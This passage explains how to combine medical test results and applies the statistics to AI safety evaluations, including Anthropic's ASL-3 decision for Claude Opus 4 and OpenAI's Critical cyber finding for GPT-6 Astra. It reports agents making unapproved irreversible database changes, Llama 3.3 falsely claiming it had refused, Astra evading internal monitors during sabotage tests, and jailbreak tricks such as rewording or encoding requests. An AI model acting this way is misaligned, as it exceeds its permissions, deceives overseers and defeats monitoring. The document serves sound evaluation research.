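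In the extreme case, B misses everyone whom A misses, plus some others. Then c is 0.08, and the any-fail rule has a sensitivity of 90%, the same as A alone. If the false alarms were independent, its specificity would still fall from 90% to 85.5%, so the clinic would get more false alarms without detecting any more cases.

When several tests give false alarms on the same subjects, the specificity of the any-fail rule is higher than it would be if the tests were independent. For three tests for the bacterium *Brucella suis* in dogs, the epiR documentation gives a calculated any-fail specificity of 87.3%, compared with 74.1% under independence. The same overlap lowers the specificity of the all-fail rule, because the later tests correct fewer of the first test's false alarms.

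This is a real danger for HIV testing. In ASLM's example, where 1% of people are infected, 1,980 people get a false alarm on the first test, and fewer than one of them would be expected to get false alarms on the next two. If one in ten of them instead had antibodies that set off all three products, there would be about 199 false diagnoses alongside the 970 correct ones, and only 83% of positive diagnoses would be right. WHO reports higher rates of false reactions in people with dengue, sleeping sickness or visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease. It therefore tells countries to choose products that share as few false reactions as possible, and to check the combination in a study before using it widely.

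### Ranking every sequence of results

The all-fail and any-fail rules are two of the ways to classify a sequence of results as positive or negative. A more general method is to calculate a likelihood ratio for each sequence, like the one for unreadable heart scans, and rank the sequences by it. Multiplying the odds of illness before the tests by a sequence's ratio gives the odds afterwards.

An inconclusive result fits into the ranking like any other. Suppose that B gives an unclear result for 10% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones, and otherwise has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. If the tests are independent and 1% of people are ill, the ranking is:

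| A | B | Share of ill people | Share of healthy people | Likelihood ratio | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 64.8% | 0.5% | 136 | 58% |
| Positive | Unclear | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18 | 15% |
| Positive | Negative | 16.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Negative | Positive | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Negative | Unclear | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Negative | Negative | 1.8% | 81.2% | 0.022 | 0.02% |

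The clinic then uses the formula for acting on unclear heart scans to set a cut-off, and counts every sequence above it as positive. If the benefit of treating an ill person is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the cut-off is a ratio of 11, and only the top two rows count as positive. If the benefit is 60 times the harm, the cut-off is 1.65 and the top four rows count. Beyond about 450 times, even a negative result on A with an unclear result on B would count as positive.

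The meaning of an unclear result therefore depends on the result of the other test. A person who tested positive on A is still strongly suspected of being ill, but an unclear result hardly matters for someone who tested negative on A. The worst-verdict rule is cruder because it fails everyone with one positive and one negative, although that combination is only weak evidence of illness in this example.

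The same arithmetic shows why tiebreakers work badly for HIV. By ASLM's figures, if 1% of people are infected, about 49 people in 100,000 would test positive, then negative, then positive on a third product. If the third result decided the diagnosis, all 49 would be diagnosed with HIV, although 39 of them would be uninfected. In one study cited by WHO, tiebreakers had caused 123 of 129 false-positive diagnoses.

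People with an inconclusive HIV status can also have very different chances of infection, depending on their sequence of results. On these figures, someone with two positives followed by a negative third test has about a 20% chance of being infected. A status is also inconclusive after a positive first test, a negative second test and a positive repeat of the first. If the repeat were independent of the original result, the chance of infection would again be about 20%. But if something in a person's blood caused a false reaction, it will probably do so again when the clinic repeats the test. If it always did, about 1,950 people in 100,000 would have this sequence, and only 0.5% of them would be infected. That is lower than the 1% chance they had before any test, because a negative on the second test is stronger evidence than a positive on the first. This low figure also makes it easier to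 defend WHO's default of reporting a repeated inconclusive result as negative.

### What studies of test combinations have found

The number of possible rules grows very fast with the number of tests. Two tests have four possible sequences of results, and a rule can divide these into positive and negative in 16 ways. Three tests allow 256 rules, and four allow 65,536. Böttcher and colleagues wrote a program that searches all the rules for the best trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity, assuming that the tests' errors are independent.

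They applied it to three COVID-19 antigen tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens. Apart from calling everyone positive or everyone negative, four of the 256 rules stood out:

| Counts as positive | Sensitivity | False alarms among healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens positive | 68.7% | 0% |
| Siemens positive, or both others positive | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Siemens or Abbott positive | 92.1% | 0.3% |
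| Any of the three positive | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The list omits a simple majority of the three tests. That rule would raise as few false alarms as the one in the second row but catch only 79% of infected people, because a positive from Siemens alone would not count. The ranking depends on the Siemens test never raising a false alarm, but the data were also compatible with a 2% false-alarm rate. The real gain from combining the tests may also be smaller, because all three detect viral proteins and a person carrying little virus could easily test negative on all of them.

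In *A new combination testing methodology to identify accurate and economical point-of-care testing* (2021), Jain, Jónasson and colleagues counted how often each sequence of results occurred in real samples, so they did not have to assume that the tests were independent. They used eight rapid COVID-19 antibody tests, 300 blood samples with antibodies and 500 from before the pandemic, although not every sample had every test. No single test met the British regulator's standard of 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity. One pair met it under the any-fail rule, with 98.4% sensitivity and 98.0% specificity, although the two tests had sensitivities of only 82.7% and 88.0% on their own.

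That is slightly better than the independence formula predicts for this pair, even though Jain and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.75 between tests. Their figure seems to cover ill and healthy people together. If so, most of the correlation arises because the tests detect the same antibodies. Tests this accurate would show a correlation of about 0.7 in such a group even if their errors were independent. A high overall correlation is therefore not enough to show that two tests tend to make errors on the same people. To check that, evaluators need to measure the correlation separately among ill people and among healthy people.

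A third test helped when the standard was raised to a specificity of at least 99.5%. The best pair of tests then had a sensitivity of 83.7%, while one set of three reached 95.8%. Jain and colleagues seem to have chosen the rules and measured their accuracy on the same samples, which tends to overstate how well the chosen rules would do on new samples.

The best rule also depends on how likely the patient is to have the condition. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compared ways of combining blood tests for prostate cancer, considering the cost of testing and the benefits and harms of what follows. For one set of values, it was best not to test men whose probability of cancer was below 12%. The all-fail rule with two blood tests was best from 12% to 27%, a single test from 27% to 44%, and the any-fail rule from 44% to 63%. Above 63%, it was best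 to go straight to a biopsy.

### What carries over to an agent

These methods all assume that every test checks the same subject for the same condition, as when evaluators run several tests on one fine-tune. Even then, waiting 14 days to retest would not help, because a model's weights don't change in that time as a patient's antibodies do. A retest helps only if it removes whatever made the first result unclear.

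The formulas do not suit the example agent, whose developer ran one test on each of three configurations. If each test has a sensitivity of 90%, the any-fail formula gives a combined sensitivity of 99.9%. But if only the fine-tune has the hazard, only the test on the fine-tune can detect it, and its sensitivity is still 90%. The all-fail rule would be much worse, because the agent would fail only if both safe configurations also failed by mistake. With independent errors and a specificity of 90%, the chance of blocking the agent would be less than 1%.

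## 520 harmful requests and no failure: when a clean result is still inconclusive

The formulas for HIV tests treat each test as a single event with a positive or negative result. A safety test of a language model usually consists of hundreds of trials, and evaluators have to turn the number of failures into a verdict. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so the hazard is often a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.

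AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses them all, and the developer wants to know whether its harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that this result provides 0.375 bits of evidence for the lower rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would complete 520 independent trials without a failure 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a model with a rate of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is 59/77, so the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, whereas one bit of evidence would halve them. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the higher one still has a probability of 44% after it.

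One harmful answer to the 520 requests would have been stronger evidence in the other direction. It would have provided 0.625 bits and raised the probability from 50% to 61%. But a clean result can be quite informative about more common hazards. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 refusals lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

### A rule with three verdicts

Evaluators usually want to know whether the harm rate is below a threshold, not which of two rates is correct. For this they can use a confidence interval, a range of harm rates that fit the results reasonably well. In the table below, a model with a harm rate at the upper end of the interval would get a result this good or better only 5% of the time, and a model with a rate at the lower end would get a result this bad or worse only 5% of the time. The model passes if the whole interval is below the threshold,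 and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the threshold is inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

| Harmful answers in 520 trials | Confidence interval | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.57% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 0.01% to 0.91% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 2 | 0.07% to 1.21% | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.16% to 1.48% | Inconclusive | Fail |
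| 10 | 1.05% to 3.24% | Fail | Fail |

With a threshold of 0.1%, no result from 520 trials can count as a pass. The test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, which the developer could have worked out before running it.

A model can also receive an inconclusive verdict when it poses a serious hazard. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, five times the lower threshold, would give two or fewer harmful answers to 520 requests about half the time. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same rule to laser-based object detection, warns that the limit may have been exceeded even when the result is "not determined".

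*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the rule to the success rate of AI agents, so the comparison is reversed and an agent passes if the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold. In its worked example, the threshold is 85% and the interval starts at 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive.

Some evaluators use a stricter version, in which a system fails if the best estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, even when the interval includes the threshold. Eight of the 20 tests in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) use this rule. One harmful answer in 520 is a rate of 0.19%, so it would be a fail at a threshold of 0.1%. The stricter rule gives fewer inconclusive results, but a model with a true rate of 0.05% would fail 23% of the time.

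Evaluators need both ends of the interval because the upper end alone can identify a pass but can't distinguish a fail from an inconclusive result. Medical trials designed to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one have had the same problem. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* describes a comparison of antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis that counted as inconclusive under a one-sided interval. A two-sided interval showed that antibiotics had done worse by 21 to 33 percentage points.

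### How many trials a pass takes

After n trials without a failure, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A pass therefore requires 299 clean trials at a threshold of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

Each harmful answer increases the number of trials a model needs to pass. At a threshold of 0.1%, a model needs about 4,740 trials if it gives one harmful answer and about 6,290 if it gives two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying systems trained by trial and error, deals with this by adding trials only while a pass still looks achievable.

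A safe model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a harmful answer. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, evaluators would need to run about 19,400 trials and accept up to 12 harmful answers.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model shows the dangerous capability at or above the threshold rate, and they reject that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for the assumption to be plausible. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small test leaves the assumption in place. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered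 for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Under the three-way rule, a clean result from such a test may be inconclusive.

Studies that measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task have the same weakness. If participants with the model do not do significantly better than those without it, the study may have had too few participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether the whole plausible range of effects lies within limits chosen in advance. It also recommends making such studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and says that many existing studies are too small.

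All these sample sizes are valid only if the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper end of the interval for a clean result then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%, and the model no longer passes at a threshold of 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence instead.

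What counts as a trial can also be unclear. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged worse than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, which is inconclusive at a 1% threshold. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and counted only prompts, so readers can't work out the harm rate per answer.

The 5% limit on false passes doesn't depend on how bad a false pass would be. Kaur gives a rule that does, similar to the formula for unclear heart scans. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, the test has to lower the odds of danger by a factor of 100. With candidate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, that takes 9,204 trials without a failure.

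### Stopping early without cheating

Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in, but with an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checks make false passes more likely. Suppose a developer checks after 2,995, 4,742 and 6,294 trials and stops as soon as the model passes. A model with a true harm rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first check, but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three.

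The sequential probability ratio test, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to dangerous capabilities, allows for this. After each trial, the evaluators update the likelihood ratio between an unacceptable rate and an acceptable one, and they stop when it reaches an upper or lower limit. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the acceptable rate is 0.05%, and the evaluators accept a 5% chance of passing a model with the higher rate and a 20% chance of failing one with the lower rate. The model then passes if the ratio falls to 1/16 and fails if it rises to 4.75.

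Each harmless answer lowers the ratio by 0.05%, and each harmful one doubles it. A model that never gives a harmful answer passes after about 5,540 trials, and each harmful answer adds about 1,390 trials to the number needed to pass. Three harmful answers in the first 1,000 trials end the test with a fail. After 520 trials with no harmful answers, the ratio is still 0.77, so the result is inconclusive if the developer runs out of money at that point.

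The standard approximation gives an average of about 12,400 trials for a model with the lower rate, over a third fewer than the 19,400 in a fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

A different kind of sequential test deals with failures that nobody has thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. The developer can check their upper limit on this chance any number of times, and the overall error rate stays at 5%.

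They tried the method in simulations based on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, because the agents failed often and in many ways, and new kinds kept turning up. If no failures occurred, 29 sessions would be enough to show that the chance of any failure was below 10%. The method does not count known kinds of failure against an agent, on the reasoning that developers can fix them or plan for them, so an agent could meet the 10% limit and still fail frequently.

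Labelling the failures also takes a lot of work. In one version, an AI judge labelled every session and people checked only a sample. That cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896, but the evaluators had to run 8,943 sessions to allow for the judge's mistakes.

Stopping rules designed for ordinary benchmarks may not suit rare hazards. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a program that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough. In nine experiments, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the planned trials with little effect on the scores. But the lowest of those scores was about 5%, and the program's usual target is an interval 5 percentage points wide. For scores below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 1 point, which is still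 ten times a threshold of 0.1%. Precision is the wrong goal for a release decision because a narrow interval can still include the threshold, and a wide one can lie entirely above it.

### An agent that does damage in 5 runs out of 32

Agent tests are slower and more expensive than single questions, so evaluators may run each task only a few times. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) examined what a single run can miss by putting nine models in simulated company software for customer service and IT support, where they could change records in a database. The study covered 20 tasks and 2,128 runs, with most tasks repeated 8 or 16 times per model. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the records before and after to detect unauthorised, irreversible changes.

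In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The 95% interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the model would fail at a threshold of 1%, and the result would be inconclusive at 10%.

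No model did damage on every run of any task; the highest rate was 12 out of 16, so a single run can miss a dangerous task. But Khurdi wrote the tasks to produce damage on some runs and not others, so we can't infer from the study how common this pattern is in ordinary use. The plan written before the experiment also classed the runs on Claude models as exploratory.

The pattern complicates retesting. If an agent does damage in one run and none in the next, both results can be right, and together they amount to one failure in two runs. A later test can overrule an earlier one if it shows that the earlier one was faulty, for example because the program misread the database. Otherwise the evaluators should count all the runs together.

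### Showing that every configuration is safe

A developer who wants to claim that every configuration of an agent has a harm rate below the threshold doesn't need a stricter standard for each test. Other claims based on repeated testing usually do need one, because each test is another chance of a mistake.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for manufactured goods, using the example of upholstery fabric that had to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. If a buyer tests each property with at most a 5% chance of a false pass, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, the chance of accepting fabric that fails to meet at least one standard is also at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

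If the agent is unsafe, at least one configuration is over the threshold. The agent can pass only if that configuration passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The risk of wrongly passing an unsafe agent is greatest when one configuration is just over the threshold and the others are very safe. If two are over and their tests are independent, the risk falls to at most 0.25%.

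Requiring every configuration to pass means that safe agents often don't pass. If each of six safe configurations has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all six pass only 26% of the time. Configurations built on one base model will probably tend to pass or not pass together, which would raise that figure, but it can't exceed 80%. For all six to pass 80% of the time in independent tests, each configuration needs a 96% chance of passing. At a threshold of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.05%, that requires about 35,000 trials per configuration instead of 19,400.

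Pooling trials from several configurations can save money, but the result applies only to their average failure rate. If a developer runs 130 trials on each of four configurations and sees no failures in the 520 trials, the upper end of the interval is 0.57% for the average and 2.3% for any one configuration. Users who mostly work with the worst configuration would face its rate, not the average. In the example agent, the fine-tune with the adapter has had no trials, so its interval runs from 0% to 100%.

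The guarantee also depends on what the developer does with a configuration that doesn't pass. If the developer removes it and releases the rest, the agent no longer has to pass every test. Suppose four configurations are all just over the threshold. The chance that at least one passes by mistake and is released is about 19% if the tests are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of configurations. Passing at a threshold of 0.1% then takes 4,380 clean trials per configuration instead of 2,995. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide this correction, and a related one called Simes, for evaluators who test several capabilities at once.

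The same distinction explains why *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* tells developers to divide the error rate when a safety argument relies on several results. They need to do this if each result has to be right separately. Berger's proof shows that they don't need to if the only claim is that all the configurations are safe and one missing pass blocks the agent.

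### What more trials cannot repair

More trials make the estimate of a test's failure rate more precise, but that rate may have little to do with the hazard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that succeeding at a task proves a model has at least that much ability, while predicting how it will behave in real use depends on how closely the test tasks resemble real ones.

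Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.06 for similarity to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But if a model is harmful only in response to requests the test leaves out, even a million clean trials will not reveal it. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it, and a model trained to refuse the standard wording may comply with the new one.

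The grading can be wrong too. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers at random, 520 clean trials show a harm rate below about 1.1% instead of 0.57%, and the developer can compensate by running twice as many trials. More trials don't help when the grader always misses the same kind of failure. In Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs and stated each time that it had refused. An evaluator who read only the final statements would have recorded all 16 runs as safe, and further runs would not have revealed the error.

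Extra trials are equally unhelpful with a saturated test, or with a model that behaves differently because it can tell it is being tested.

A more probing test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur imagines a team of experts who spend a campaign trying to get a harmful answer and would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign would lower the odds of danger by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts would at the rates used earlier. If the team succeeded with 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five unsuccessful campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than that one. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts choose each prompt in light of the previous answers.

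Those percentages are made up, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. To measure the first, evaluators can run the test on a model they know has the hazard and see how often they detect it. Developers often have such a model, according to Kaur, but almost none report the result.

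## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra: an unclear result treated as a failure

A developer with an inconclusive result can run a better test, but has to decide how to handle the model in the meantime. Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as did OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Both companies strengthened their safeguards as if the model had failed, and kept testing.

### Why Anthropic could not clear Opus 4

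Anthropic's safety policy sets levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels, and the capability thresholds that trigger them. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 had run under the second level, ASL-2. A model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch of Opus 4 that a model also needs them if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's hypothesis test.

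The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, are of two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in test, which is harder to run, can show that it is above. Some tests had both cut-offs, with an inconclusive zone between them:

| Test | Rules the hazard out | Rules the hazard in | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
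| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | 2.8× or less | 5× or more | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

In the uplift test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The average score was 25% without a model, 63% with Opus 4 and 42% with Sonnet 4. Uplift is the score with the model divided by the score without it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53×.

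Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to count as a pass. That seems reasonable for such small groups. If the group without a model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86×, over the limit. The trial also had little chance of producing a clear fail. Because the group without a model averaged 25%, the uplift would have been only 4× even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan.

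Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved only a little. Results on other tests hardly changed. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, both models did better than experts on 17, which was well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Every participant in the uplift trial still made critical mistakes.

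Under the worst-verdict rule, Opus 4 would have failed, because its score on the first virology task was above the upper cut-off. Sonnet 4 would have been inconclusive, because both its virology scores were in the middle zone. Anthropic was more lenient, judging Opus 4 inconclusive and passing Sonnet 4. Each model's tests all concerned the same hazard, so some could reasonably outweigh others, but Anthropic did not publish a formula for weighing them. The pass for Sonnet 4 relied partly on an uplift trial of an earlier version, which Anthropic said was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned further tests but did not expect them to change the verdict.

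Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 saved during training, including some without safety training, because some did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. Decision-makers saw every snapshot's scores, so a high score from one could count against the model even if the released version scored lower.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards were

The first set of safeguards limits what users can get from the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Slower monitoring looks for attacks the classifiers missed, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Vetted users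 can get exemptions for legitimate work.

The second set has more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Some require two people to authorise access to the weights. Others limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take a long time.

A model with new safeguards is a new configuration and needs its own test. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of plainly harmful requests without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. When the company repeated the biology requests with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. But people trying to bypass the classifiers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified remedies for them.

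The decision rested on an earlier plan as well as the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections in place before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them with use. The tests of Opus 4 gave it no reason to change that plan.

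Anthropic also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It had to do this because ASL-3 safeguards might otherwise have been too weak for the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

Sonnet 4, released the same day as Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2. Under the worst-verdict rule, the overall verdict for an agent that used both models would be inconclusive. This does not mean Sonnet 4 needed its own classifiers, because the doubt was about Opus 4. But each model was evaluated separately, so the two verdicts do not cover an agent in which one model completes the other's work.

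### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's previous models had reached at most High, the level below. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

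Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A fail at the Critical level means the company must halt further development, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began using automated monitors to check the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training, and to alert staff who could interrupt risky activity. The partial pause fits the framework if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether they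 did.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

The inconclusive result caused only part of the slowdown. During an earlier security test, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future Astra versions for longer. The stricter controls of August came on top of these measures.

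### More tests, and a fail

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on one test, but its training data might have included some of the software flaws used in that test. OpenAI therefore built a new version from more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a general goal and let it work without guidance on widely used, well-protected software. It found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first successful attack on a browser targeted a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded.

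Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Irregular gave Astra 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results don't refute OpenAI's, because the two companies used different targets and conditions. For example, Irregular's systems had no internet access, while in OpenAI's tests Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. However, the definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI withheld most of the details, so outsiders can't check how it interpreted "many".

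OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had failed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added monitoring to every use of the released model that involves tools. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On 22 September it released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High rather than Critical in hacking ability. An agent that combined Astra with either would again contain models with different verdicts.

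### What the rule gains and costs

The two companies followed roughly the same rule, which was to use the safeguards for the highest level of danger that the tests could not rule out and to keep testing. This is like counting unreadable heart scans as positive, but the consequences are milder than an outright block because the developer can still release the model once the safeguards are in place.

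Astra shows how treating an inconclusive result as a failure can help. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and later tests showed that it was. If OpenAI had treated the inconclusive result as a pass, it could have continued to develop Astra under controls meant for a less dangerous model during the 25 days between the two announcements. There is no evidence that the precaution prevented an attack, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to tighten its security.

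Imposing safeguards early also does little good if they would not contain a model above the threshold. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions in ordinary tests.

If later tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, OpenAI would still have delayed parts of its development and paid for extra monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put that monitoring at about 20% in additional computing. If the safeguards had stayed on at release, they could also have disrupted users' work. OpenAI warned that they could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

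Some of this downside can be measured. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they blocked about one in 21 instead of one in 100. They also refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2%. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology, so these figures illustrate the effects of tighter safeguards in general, not of the August decision.

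The extra burden on users may have been smaller for security work. Defenders sometimes need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Without special access, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol had completed only 5%. With the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, Astra completed 92%. Exemptions like this reduce the harm of treating a safe model as unsafe, at least for users who can get them.

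To weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, developers would need to know how often models with inconclusive results turn out to be dangerous. Two cases are too few to establish that, especially when the outcome of only one is known.

### "Treated as" and "reached"

A model treated as dangerous has the same safeguards as one shown to be dangerous, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI stated that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, which describes a fail, but a few paragraphs later concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High", which describes an inconclusive result. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

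The biology tests support the more cautious wording. Astra was above the threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI was considering retiring two of those three because they might be saturated. On one of them, 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, the verdict also depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold, and declined to answer fully on another 27%. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct in case the model knew the answer, which raised the score to 90%. Leaving them out, as SecureBio did in its own tests, would give 86%. Counting refusals as correct was a precaution within one test, and OpenAI took a second precaution when it treated the mixed set of results as a fail.

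Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 launched, also confused an unclear result with a failure. It said both that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and that Anthropic had announced that the model had reached ASL-3. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

The distinction matters for the article's main criticism, which concerns Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy still did not fully define ASL-4. The definition was due if Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, but a strict reader could argue that it was not yet due if Anthropic was only treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model.

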